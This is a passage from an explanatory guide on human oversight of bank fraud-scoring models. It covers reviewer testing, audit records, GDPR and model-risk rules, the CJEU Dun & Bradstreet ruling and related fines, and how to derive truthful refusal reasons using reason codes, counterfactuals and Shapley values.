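Most live cases have no known answer, but a second analyst can decide a random sample of them again without seeing the score or the first decision. The bank then has to allow for chance agreement. If both analysts refuse 90% of cases, they would agree 82% of the time even if neither read the file (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives their agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. If they agree on 85% of cases, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which is poor.

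The bank can also measure how much the score influences its reviewers by showing it to a random half of the second analysts. If analysts who don't see the score release 30% of cases and those who see it release 12%, the score is making them refuse more often. This comparison doesn't show whether the score makes them more accurate. In the more realistic of the two retailer studies, analysts refused fewer honest customers when they could see the score.

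Two analysts can also agree because they share a mistake, such as treating a new phone as near-proof of theft. The second analyst also usually depends on the first one's notes of any call to the customer. Blind review is better at finding inconsistency than at establishing accuracy. If it shows that one analyst refuses far more often than colleagues with similar cases, the bank should reopen that analyst's earlier refusals. The ICO asks for a process that allows this.

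### Evidence from live cases

Software can record how long each case stayed open, which records the analyst looked at and whether anyone called the customer. A decision made in 20 seconds on a file that takes four minutes to read is hard to defend. A long time is weaker evidence of a careful review, since the analyst may have left the case open during a break. The bank should examine the whole distribution as well as the average, because the average would be five minutes even if nine in ten cases took one minute and the tenth took 41.

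Reversals after a challenge are direct evidence that a person can change the result for a real customer. The reversal rate is a bad estimate of how often the bank is wrong, because people who challenge a refusal are more likely to be honest than those who don't. If 50 of 1,000 refused customers complain and the bank reverses 30 of those refusals, the reversal rate is 60%, but the other 950 refusals could be nearly all correct or mostly wrong. Reversals are more useful for checking earlier human reviews. If an analyst had already confirmed most of the 30 refusals, the first review was weak, unless the customers supplied evidence the analyst could not have obtained.

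The bank can also measure what proportion of released payments later turn out to be fraudulent. If reviewers released payments at random, 28.6% of them would be fraudulent, the same proportion as among the alerts. In the planted-case example, about 160 of the 1,659 payments the reviewers released would be fraudulent, or just under 10%. The bank has to wait for victims to notice and report the fraud, so last week's figure will be too low. Reviewers can also get a figure near zero by releasing only the most obvious false alarms, so a low figure isn't necessarily good.

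### The record of one case

Test results show how a team performs, but when the customer with the €1,800 deposit complains, the bank has to show what happened in that particular case, perhaps two years later and after the analyst has left.

| What to keep | Detail for the €1,800 payment | Why it matters later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model and written rules in use at 1:10 a.m. | A retrained model may give another score |
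| Inputs | Every value as it stood at that moment | The phone and payee are no longer new |
| Score and threshold | 0.83, against a threshold of 0.80 | Someone can check that the system followed its own rule |
| What the reviewer saw | Screens, documents and any AI summary, in order | The analyst could weigh only the evidence on display |
| Reasons | The facts relied on, and why other options were worse | A bare click looks like a rubber stamp |
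| Times | Alert, suspension, opening of the file, call and decision | They show whether a person acted before the customer was affected |
| Outcome | The release, the restored login and any later fraud report | The bank can check whether the decision took effect and was right |

The ICO wants an audit trail of the key decision points and the factors considered at each. The firm should also understand why the system did not select any alternatives it evaluated. The bank can test its records by asking someone outside the fraud team to rebuild a few random cases each month. If that person runs the stored inputs through the stored model and gets 0.61 instead of the original 0.83, the records are missing something. When a vendor supplies the score, the contract has to give the bank access to the model version and inputs.

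Reasons are the hardest part to record well. The Dutch draft gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership but begins to doubt this because an algorithm scored the applicant nine. Because a number looks more solid than an impression, the form should let a fraud analyst record observations that fit no category, such as "customer paused and asked someone else before answering", which may be important evidence. Analysts should be able to add to an entry later but not rewrite it. The bank should delete records once it no longer needs them for reviews, legal claims or audits.

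### The impact assessment and the model-risk file

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a firm to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Such processing includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike Article 22, Article 35 applies even when those decisions are not solely automated, so adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a bank from the assessment.

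The assessment has to describe the processing, its necessity, the risks and the measures that address them. The thresholds and the points at which people step in belong in the description of the processing, the false-alarm rates under risks, and the reviewer tests and their targets under measures. The bank has to revisit the assessment when the risk changes, for example if it lowers its refusal threshold or doubles each analyst's caseload. Individual case records should stay in a separate, restricted system, and the assessment should state what they contain and who can open them.

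Banks also have rules for managing model risk, the risk of harm from a model's errors or misuse. The current UK version is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect on 17 May 2024. According to the regulator's website, it applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have approval to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and covers all models they use to inform business decisions. Firms should keep an inventory of each model's purpose, limits and validation findings, and internal audit should check that the controls work.

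Their policies must also cover "model adjustments and overrides to reflect use of expert-judgement". That phrase appears in a list of remedies for a model's weaknesses, so it may refer more to general corrections to a model than to an analyst releasing one payment. Including the reviewer tests in these policies would still be sensible, because the board is supposed to receive measures of how well the firm oversees expert judgement.

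In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other banking regulators on 17 April 2026, replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering work. A bank policy that still cites either one is out of date. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It calls for comparing a model's outputs with what actually happened, so the follow-up of refused customers clearly belongs in the file.

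The guidance has gaps for a fraud team, however. It excludes simple rule-based software, generative AI and AI agents, so it covers the model that produced the 0.83 but not the agent that summarised the case. It does not discuss reviewers who override individual decisions. It also defines model risk by adverse *financial* consequences, but wrongly refusing a customer may cost the bank almost nothing. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, though they still can for breaking the law or managing a model unsafely. The UK principles are broader. They count breaches of law and damage to reputation as model risk, and under them firms should consider applying the same controls to complex rules.

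Neither set of rules replaces the impact assessment. A model can pass validation because it prevents fraud at a reasonable cost to the bank, even if the people who review its alerts almost never help an honest customer.

### What regulators have found

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment published in March, reports evidence that firms are inconsistent about meaningful human involvement. It cites a government survey of organisations using AI, in which 84% said they check the AI's outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The survey covered uses of AI in general, many of which involve no decision about a person. The organisations also judged for themselves what counted as significant.

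The figures for finance have a similar problem. According to the assessment, which draws on Bank of England research, 75% of UK financial firms used AI in 2024. Of their AI applications, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infers that fully automated decisions are uncommon because people usually remain involved.

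Its own recruitment inquiry casts doubt on that inference, because most of the employers used the same label but could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. If banks use the label as loosely, the true share of fully automated decisions is well above 2%.

The recruitment findings don't establish that fraud teams behave the same way. Fraud analysts are specialists, and some of them call the customer. But every large fraud operation has the conditions that worried the ICO: a high volume of cases and a score that sorts them in advance. A regulator that has seen employers' procedures fail in practice is unlikely to accept a bank's written procedure as sufficient proof. The Dutch authority's fine against Uber shows that such a disagreement can be expensive.

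### When the log helps the other side

Detailed records can also hurt the bank. In *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, the American lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau warn that documented alerts and review decisions may affect lawsuits over the financial exploitation of older people. They expect disputes over which of these records a bank must hand over and what it knew before it released a suspect payment.

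Suppose the landlord in the running case was a fraudster after all, with a forged tenancy agreement and access to someone else's flat. According to the log, the model estimated the probability of fraud at 0.83, and an analyst released the money the next morning. The customer's lawyer will quote both facts. The bank can respond with the rest of the entry, which records the call and the answers that cut the probability to about 0.20. One in five such releases would still end in fraud, and a court might think that too many. But the bank can at least explain why it thought refusing would do more harm.

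If analysts stop recording their reasons, the bank loses its defence but keeps the evidence against it, because the software records the alert anyway. Records are especially important in the EU, where new payment rules will require the bank to prove that it handled a suspicious payment properly. In the United States, some claims depend on whether the bank actually knew about the exploitation, which might tempt a bank to avoid reviewing alerts closely. This is risky because a jury may be no kinder to a bank that ignored its own warnings. Deleting records once a lawsuit is likely can bring separate penalties.

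The greater danger is that analysts will protect themselves by refusing more payments, since they already have more to fear from releasing a fraud than from refusing an honest payment. Planting false alarms partly corrects this imbalance because the bank then records wrongful refusals as well. The results may also come up in court. If a bank learns that its reviewers refuse a quarter of honest customers or release a fifth of frauds, it should record what it changed in response and when it retested the reviewers.

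## What an explanation to the customer must contain

A customer can't usefully challenge a refusal without knowing what caused it. If the bank says only that it stopped the €1,800 deposit for security reasons, the customer might send a copy of their passport when the real problem was the new phone. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, but it doesn't define the phrase. The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a phone contract.

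### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, had automatically rated her creditworthiness as too low. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic behind its rating. The firm argued that a trade secret exempted it from telling her anything more. It had already sent her a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. But that score indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

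In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm had not explained enough. The firm disclosed nothing further, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already complied. CK went back to court. The court's expert concluded that she needed the data about her, the formula, the value it gave each fact, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. To let her check this, the firm would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

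### What the firm has to explain

The CJEU held that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show them which of their data the firm used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. If the bank's fraud model had 300 decision trees and each ran five checks on the €1,800 payment, a full description would list 1,500 results, and the customer still wouldn't know why the bank refused. A firm can't avoid the duty by saying its model is complicated.

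The explanation has to cover the individual result as well as the system. According to *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, a commentary by University of Amsterdam researcher Metikoš (2025), this contradicts an influential reading of the GDPR. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the regulation entitled people to learn only how a system works in general.

The word "actually" also means that the explanation must give the real basis for the decision. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the assessment that the operator relied on, and why this differed from the score it sent CK. Likewise, a bank can't invent a plausible reason after the event. Alvarez & Marsal's *Privacy in the Banking Sector* (2023) describes a British private bank that told a public figure it was closing their account for commercial reasons. The customer asked for their data and received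 meeting minutes showing that their political views were part of the reason.

The CJEU suggested that one way to explain a profile like CK's is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Specialists call this a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU said only that the Vienna court could find it sufficient, so a bank should not assume that one such sentence will always be enough.

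Counterfactuals also serve a different purpose in fraud cases, where they mainly help customers contest the decision. A rejected borrower who learns that a smaller loan would have been approved can apply for one, but a tenant who learns that the bank would have executed a payment to a familiar payee still needs to pay the new landlord. However, if the tenant knows that the new phone and payee mattered, they know what to prove. According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the explanation is to enable people to contest the decision.

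The right to an explanation may not cover decisions in which a person took a real part. Metikoš notes that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the right to fully automated decisions in the Uber and Ola cases, although the GDPR's wording allows a broader reading. A customer whose payment an analyst refused might therefore get their data but no explanation of the logic behind the decision. The EU's new payment rules will partly fill this gap, because they require reasons for a refused payment whether a person or a system refused it.

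### Trade secrets and other people's data

If a firm believes that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, the judgment requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The authority or court must weigh each case separately and can't let the firm withhold the entire explanation.

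Disputes over trade secrets should be rare if firms explain their decisions at the right level of detail. Telling a customer that a new phone counted heavily in the decision reveals nothing about the model's code or training data. Metikoš reports that Dutch courts have rejected secrecy arguments from Twitter, Uber and Ola. The same applies to a bank that buys its scores from a vendor, because the CJEU's ruling also covers third parties' secrets.

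A more serious difficulty in fraud cases is that an explanation may reveal other people's data. Suppose the score was high partly because another bank had reported the landlord's account. Explaining this to the tenant would disclose a suspicion about the landlord, who may be innocent. The tenant's bank might have to leave that factor out and say that it has done so.

### The Dutch draft guidance

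The Dutch data protection authority has turned the judgment into more practical instructions in draft guidelines published on 21 April 2026, which Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises. The consultation closed on 26 May. The details may still change, as CPDP's conference notice *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making* reports that the authority planned to issue the guidance later in the year.

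The draft separates a general explanation, which describes how the system treats everyone, from a specific one about a single decision.

| | General explanation | Specific explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When | Without a request, usually before the decision | On request |
| Data | Every category the system may use | The facts it used about this person |
| Logic | How much the factors count overall | How much they counted here, with the main steps and any scores along the way |
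| In the running case | "We check whether the device and the payee are new" | "You used a phone that you registered on Monday" |

The usual one-month limit for answering requests is too long when a payment has been stopped. The bank should therefore give the specific reasons in the refusal message itself, as the new payment rules will require.

The authority recommends presenting the explanation in layers. The first layer gives the decision, its consequences, the data that mattered most and the customer's rights. Customers can then click through to a fuller account. This suits a banking app, where few people will read a page of text late at night but some will want it the next day.

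The authority, citing an Amsterdam court, advises against using "may", "could" and "possibly" in explanations. A customer who reads "We may have considered your device" cannot tell whether the device affected the decision. PPC Land quotes an example of bad wording from the draft, in which a rejected borrower reads that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The improved version says that the size of the loan had the greatest influence.

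Scores that a firm calculates about someone are personal data, and the authority considers that people can ask for them. The customer with the deposit could therefore request their score of 0.83. Without an explanation, they could easily misread it as an 83% chance that they are a criminal. The bank should explain that the score is about the payment, and that the customer is the victim in many frauds.

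According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026), the authority believes that no current technique can adequately explain the most complex models, so firms using them are unlikely to meet their obligations. A firm must check that it can explain a model's decisions before it uses the model. It can't rely on a language model's explanation of its own decision, since the answer wouldn't show how the model had reached it. A bank choosing between two fraud models should therefore compare both how much fraud they catch and how well it can explain their refusals.

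### How much a bank may hold back from fraudsters

Banks have a better reason for secrecy than most firms, because criminals could use an explanation to avoid detection. Metikoš reports that in September 2024 the online bank Bunq persuaded a court in The Hague that explaining its fraud detection could help criminals in this way and undermine the bank's legal duties. The CJEU's judgment five months later dealt with trade secrets and other people's data, and did not rule on this argument.

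Under the Dutch draft, a real risk of manipulation can justify a shorter explanation but never a complete refusal to explain. The firm must identify the particular risk, as a general worry is not enough. It must also tell the customer that it has limited the explanation and why, and that they can complain to the authority or go to court.

This approach also avoids a practical problem with the CJEU's procedure. Read literally, the judgment would require a bank to send material to the authority whenever it withheld a protected detail, which could mean thousands of files a month. If the bank tells customers what kind of detail it has left out, the authority can concentrate on cases where a customer objects. The CJEU might not accept this shortcut.

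The bank has a much stronger case for withholding exact thresholds and amounts than for withholding the main reasons for its decision, because thresholds and amounts would tell a thief more. A thief who has just set up the customer's account on another phone already knows that the phone is new, but doesn't know that the bank refuses payments with a fraud score above 0.80, or that a transfer of €900 would have gone through.

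### The UK duty to inform

In the UK, Article 22C requires a firm to tell customers about a significant automated decision even if they don't ask. The article doesn't specify how detailed the reasons must be. A message saying only "our software refused your payment, and you can ask for a review" might satisfy it on a narrow reading, but would leave the customer with little to say in the review.

People in the UK can still ask for meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. UK courts may consider the CJEU's 2025 judgment when interpreting this right, but they don't have to follow it. A bank with customers in both the UK and the EU is better off sending them the same specific explanation. A less detailed version for UK customers would save little effort, since the bank has to identify the reasons anyway.

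### Two fines for answers that were too general

In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 over a credit card application. The bank collected applicants' income, occupation and personal details through an online form. Its software combined this information with data from outside sources and rejected one applicant without giving any particular reason. He had a good credit score and a high regular income, so he asked why. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the bank replied with generic information about its scoring process.

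The authority expected the bank to give the main reasons for the rejection, including the data behind it, the deciding factors and the criteria for rejecting applicants. These details come from NCPDP's *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, a notice by Moldova's regulator that wrongly attributes the fine to Germany's federal authority. The bank's high turnover and the deliberate design of its application and information process counted against it. Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, said that firms must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner" (IAPP, *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making*). The fine was more than half of the €549,410 that the authority imposed on private organisations that year, by its own figures (BlnBDI, 2024).

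In a similar case, Hamburg's authority (HmbBfDI) imposed a larger fine, of €492,000, on a financial company, as it announced in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). Software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When they asked for reasons, the company's replies were too general for them to follow the decisions, according to the authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*. The company should have explained its criteria when it collected the data and then, on request, told each applicant which factors had decided their case.

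The Hamburg company worked with the authority on new wording that applicants could understand and that still protected its legitimate secrets. This cooperation considerably reduced the fine. The new wording also weakens the argument that a lender can't explain its refusals without revealing how its system works. The annual report doesn't reproduce the wording, which would have been useful to other firms.

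In both cases the applicants had good credit and no obvious reason to expect a rejection. A general description helps such people least, because it gives them nothing to compare with what they already know about themselves. An honest customer stopped by a fraud model also has no obvious reason to expect it, and a general description is just as little help.

Both fines concerned credit cards, and neither authority reported that the firm had suspected fraud. The Dutch fine against Uber is more relevant to suspected fraud because it also covered the failure to inform drivers whom the software suspected of it (Monterie, 2026, *AP legt Uber recordboete van 825 miljoen op*). Suspecting fraud therefore doesn't exempt a firm from explaining itself.

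### Three replies about the €1,800

Suppose the bank's software refuses the deposit outright and the customer asks why. The shortest reply is one that many customers will recognise:

> We refused your payment for security reasons.

The statement is true, but the customer learns nothing from it about the data, the logic or the result. It is even less informative than the replies in Berlin and Hamburg, and it would clearly fail the CJEU's standard.

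A more cautious bank might send a list:

> To detect possible fraud, our systems may use information about you, the payee, your account, the transaction, your device and your login session, as well as warnings from other payment providers.

This reply looks more open, and it could form part of a general explanation if the bank removed the "may" and added which factors usually count most. But it also fails as an answer to this customer, because it would be equally true of a payment that the bank had executed. If the bank could send the text of any draft reply to a customer whose payment went through, the draft doesn't explain the refusal.

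To write a specific reply, the bank needs to know which facts raised the score and what would have lowered it. Suppose it reruns the payment as if the customer had used their old phone, and the score drops from 0.83 to 0.62. That falls in the range where the bank asks for an identity check. It could then write:

> Our software refused your transfer of €1,800 at 01:10 on Tuesday. No member of staff took part. The software calculated a high risk of fraud, mainly because you used a phone you registered on Monday and had never paid this person before. The late hour counted for less. If you had used your previous phone, we would have asked for an extra identity check instead of refusing. The refusal does not mean we think you did anything wrong. You can have a person reconsider the decision by replying here or calling us at any time. It will help if you can show that you bought the phone and what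 the payment is for. We have left out the exact risk level at which we refuse payments, because criminals could use it to avoid our checks. You can complain to the data protection authority or go to court about this omission or the refusal.

| What the customer learns | "Security reasons" | List of categories | Specific reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of their data the bank used | Nothing | Categories only | The facts that mattered most |
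| How the data led to the refusal | Nothing | Nothing | Which facts raised the risk, and which counted most |
| What would have changed the result | Nothing | Nothing | Using the previous phone |
| How to contest it | Nothing | Nothing | Whom to contact and what to send |
| Does it meet the standard? | No | No, though it could be part of a general explanation | Probably |

We can say only "probably" about the specific reply because no court has ruled on a message like it. A customer could still ask for the score and the rest of the data, so the bank should have a fuller second layer of explanation ready.

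The specific reply can help criminals. If a thief ordered the payment, a message to the new phone would tell the thief why it failed. The bank should therefore send that phone a short notice and send the full reply to an address or number it held before the phone appeared. If a scammer is coaching the customer and the customer passes on the reply, the scammer can tell them to use the old phone next time. This makes the sentence about the previous phone the riskiest in the reply. A bank with evidence that criminals exploit such sentences could leave it out, since the CJEU offered counterfactuals as one possible method and the customer would still know the main reasons.

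The bank should also test the text on people outside the fraud team. It could show each version to a few dozen customers and ask what they would send to get the payment released. If most of those shown the specific reply mention the phone or the tenancy agreement, that version works.

### Does the explanation give customers any real power?

Metikoš fears that the right to an explanation has become a "paper tiger". People don't get the technical information behind a decision, because the CJEU considers it too hard for them to understand. But computer scientists could understand it and use it to find faults that the customer would miss. Metikoš also expects companies to exploit the procedure for trade-secret claims. The authorities and courts that must weigh each claim are already overloaded, so only the most determined and patient people may get an answer.

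CK's case supports the complaint about delay. Her dispute concerned a contract worth €10 a month, yet more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to return to the court in Vienna. A customer who needs a deposit released within days can't wait for a court or authority to weigh trade secrets.

The complaint about technical information is weaker when the customer only wants to correct one mistake. The formula that produced the 0.83 wouldn't help the tenant prove that the flat exists. In the earlier example, the analyst's call reduced the probability of fraud to about 0.20 without anyone examining how the model works. The customer mainly needs to know which facts caused concern. Metikoš accepts that people can still learn the main factors and how different facts would have changed the outcome.

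Even a simple explanation can expose a fault in the system. PPC Land describes a Finnish case from the Dutch draft in which a man asked why software had rejected his loan application. He learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The explanation started a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms.

That worked because the lender's system evidently took sex and language into account directly. If a fraud model flags too many older customers because they rarely use the app, as in the earlier example, each of them would receive a truthful explanation about a new device, but none would see that older customers were flagged too often. Metikoš's objection is strongest here, because finding the fault would require access to the model or to the results for many customers.

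The customer also has no easy way to check that an explanation is true. The CJEU did not give CK the list of scores that the expert had recommended for this purpose. However, it ruled only that a formula isn't a sufficient explanation to the customer. Data protection authorities can still demand the formula and any other information they need to do their work. If the bank has kept the inputs and the model version, an authority can rerun the €1,800 payment with the old phone and check whether the score falls to 0.62.

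## Deriving truthful reasons from a fraud model

For some fraud models, the bank can calculate exactly how much each fact about the €1,800 transaction raised the score, while for others it can only estimate this. With either kind, it can always rerun the model to see what the score would have been if the customer had used the old phone.

### A score that is a sum

In an additive model, each fact raises or lowers the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the other facts. The model adds these amounts as log-odds, because several large probabilities would add up to more than 1. If *p* is the probability of fraud, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.50, and each increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

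Suppose the bank replaces its hundreds of decision trees with an additive model that also gives the deposit a score of 0.83. The model starts at −6.9, which corresponds to a fraud rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Fact | Contribution to the log-odds | Effect on the odds of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −6.9 | About 1 to 1,000 |
| New device | +3.2 | Multiplied by 24.5 |
| Unusual amount | +2.6 | Multiplied by 13.5 |
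| New payee | +2.1 | Multiplied by 8.2 |
| Night | +0.9 | Multiplied by 2.5 |
| Familiar location | −0.3 | Multiplied by 0.74 |
| Total | 1.6 | About 5 to 1 |

The score is 1 / (1 + *e*^−1.6), or 0.83. A new device alone would have given 0.024, so the high score comes from the combination.

The model used exactly these numbers, so the bank can explain the score without estimating anything. However, the numbers describe the model, not the customer. The +3.2 reflects how much more often past payments from new devices were fraudulent, other things being equal, but most people with a new phone are honest.

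### Reason codes

A reason code is a short standard statement of a factor that affected a decision. The bank writes one for each factor in advance, and the software selects those with the largest contributions. For the deposit, it would select "You used a newly registered device", "The amount is high for you" and "You had not paid this person before". The familiar location lowered the score, so it can't be a reason for refusing. The reply in the earlier example listed only the phone and the payee as main reasons, which would be wrong for this model because the amount contributed more than the payee.

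Models often have several inputs for what a customer would regard as one fact. Suppose the device's +3.2 combines +1.7 for the days since registration and +1.5 for the lack of earlier payments from the phone. If the software ranked these inputs separately, both would come below the amount and the payee, and a message with two reasons wouldn't mention the phone. The bank should therefore add up the contributions of related inputs before ranking them. If a hand-written rule refused the payment, the message must give that rule as the reason, whatever the model's score was.

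According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the official interpretation of the US rules on refusing credit requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored and to include every principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. In 2025 the US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on applying these rules to complex algorithms, but the duty to give reasons remains. A list of reason codes alone would probably not be enough in the EU, where the customer must also be told how the data led to the result.

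### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation depends on the threshold as well as the model. Suppose the bank now refuses payments above 0.10, the threshold that minimised costs in the first calculation. That is −2.2 in log-odds, so the total would need to fall by 3.8 for the payment to go through, which is more than any single contribution.

Removing the new device alone brings the total to −1.6 and the score to 0.17, so the bank still refuses the payment. Removing the night hour as well brings them to −2.5 and 0.076, and the payment goes through. Calling the new phone "the" reason would therefore be misleading. A customer who believed it might find the old phone, repeat the order at two in the morning and be refused again.

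Changing the device and the amount, the device and the payee, or the amount and the payee would also have been enough. The customer can't choose a different landlord, so the most useful true sentence is "If you had used your previous phone during the day, the payment would have gone through."

At the bank's original threshold of 0.80, changing any one of the four incriminating facts would have changed the decision. Even ordering the payment by day would have lowered the score to 0.67. The bank therefore has to recalculate its counterfactuals whenever it moves a threshold.

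Saying "without the new device" also assumes that a familiar phone contributes exactly zero. A phone the customer has used for years may count in their favour. If it contributed −0.7, using it would have lowered the score to 0.091, which would have been enough on its own. The bank should recalculate the score with the customer's previous phone instead of only deleting the new device's contribution.

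In the earlier reply, the old phone lowered the score only to 0.62, because the bank was using a different model. Two models can give a payment the same score for different reasons, and an explanation is true only of the model that made the decision.

### Shapley values

Most fraud models aren't additive, so the contribution of one fact depends on the others. In a model made of decision trees, for example, a new payee may matter little when the customer uses a familiar phone but a great deal when the phone is new.

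The usual solution is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to share the proceeds of joint work. Start from a baseline payment and switch its facts, one at a time, to those of the real payment. Record how much the score changes when fact *i* is switched, and average this over every possible order:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*N*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*N*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

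*N* is the set of all facts, and the sum covers every group *S* that leaves out fact *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the facts in *S* come from the real payment and the rest come from the baseline. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley values add up to the model's output for the real payment minus its output for the baseline.

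Suppose a new device alone adds 2.1 to the log-odds, a new payee alone adds 1.0, and the two together add 5.3. The device adds 2.1 if switched first and 4.3 if switched second, so its Shapley value is 3.2. The payee adds 1.0 if switched first and 3.2 if switched second, so its Shapley value is 2.1. If the other facts behave as before, this model gives the same contributions and the same score, 0.83, as the additive model.

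With the old phone, the total would have fallen by 4.3 to −2.7 and the score to 0.063, so the payment would have gone through. Subtracting the Shapley value of 3.2 instead would give a score of 0.17, and the bank would wrongly tell the customer that the payment would not have gone through even with the old phone. The bank therefore has to rerun the model to calculate counterfactuals.

Dividing a joint effect between factors can also push an important reason off the list. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose short credit history and heavy credit use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Each interacting factor has a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either interacting factor would remove the full 4 points. If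 the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

Ranking facts by the effect of removing each one can omit facts that contributed to the decision. If either a new device or a new browser is enough to trigger the same penalty, and both are present, removing one changes nothing, so neither would be listed as a reason. A bank can rank by Shapley value and also include any fact whose removal alone would have reversed the decision.

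### Compared with what?

The reasons given for a refusal can depend more on the baseline, meaning the cases it is compared with, than on the quality of the model. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit applications from their own formula, so they knew the true risk of each one. They trained a model on the applications and explained its refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 randomly chosen applicants who had only just passed. The trained model and the true formula gave the same leading reason for 93.2% of refused applicants. But when they used the most similar applicants who had just passed instead of a random selection, the leading reason changed for 32%.

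One refused applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of their available credit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payments were the leading reason for the refusal. Everyone in the more similar group had also paid late but used less credit, so credit use became the leading reason. Each explanation was correct for the group used in the comparison.

The main reason for refusing the €1,800 payment would also depend on the comparison. The amount stands out against ordinary card purchases, but among other rental deposits neither the amount nor the new payee is remarkable, and the phone becomes the main reason. Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison close to the standard for approval, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused instead of approving. For a fraud refusal, that suggests a comparison with payments that scored just below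 the threshold.

A customer might find a comparison with their own usual payments more natural, but it would hide any reason that applies to all of their payments. For example, if the model scores older people higher, this comparison would still give age a contribution of zero, because the customer's age is the same in the refused payment and the usual ones. A bank can use this comparison in a message to a customer, but not to look for discrimination.

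Correlated inputs cause another problem. If the software switches one input and leaves a related one alone, it can create an impossible payment, such as a first payment to someone the customer has paid six times. The model never learned from such payments, so its output for them means little. To avoid this, Sudjianto and Burakov switch related inputs together as a block. The value calculated for a block generally isn't the sum of the values calculated for its inputs, so the bank has to choose the blocks beforehand.

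Alternatively, the software can fill in missing facts only with values that plausibly go with the known ones. This avoids impossible payments but can attribute evidence to a fact that the model never used. In the simulation, removing instalment debt from the true formula reduced the average evidence attributed to it among refused applicants only from 0.129 to 0.116, because people under financial stress tend to have more instalment debt. Switching whole blocks is safer for a letter that must give the factors actually used.

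### Reasons that change when the decision does not

An exact Shapley calculation with six blocks takes 64 runs of the model for each comparison record, but brute force would be impossible with 280 separate inputs. TreeSHAP, a method for models made of decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly. For other models, the software tests a random sample of combinations, and the resulting values can depend on the sample.

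In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, to calculate these values five times for the same person and model. In one example from German credit data, the first run gave the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top reasons. The second gave savings, checking account status and credit history. The model was highly confident about the refusal both times. The researchers found such disagreement across several datasets, including two on credit. Replacing the random comparison records with a fixed summary made the runs agree more, but the results could differ greatly from those based on the full data.

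A bank that uses TreeSHAP with fixed comparison records avoids this source of variation. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, tested several kinds of model on 590,540 online payments. They ranked each model's inputs by overall importance in 30 resamples of the data and measured how closely the rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Boosted trees scored 0.99, while a neural network that reads payments in sequence scored 0.50. Two methods of estimating Shapley values for that network produced rankings that correlated at only 0.49. These figures concern overall rankings, so even a score of 0.99 doesn't guarantee stable reasons for a single payment.

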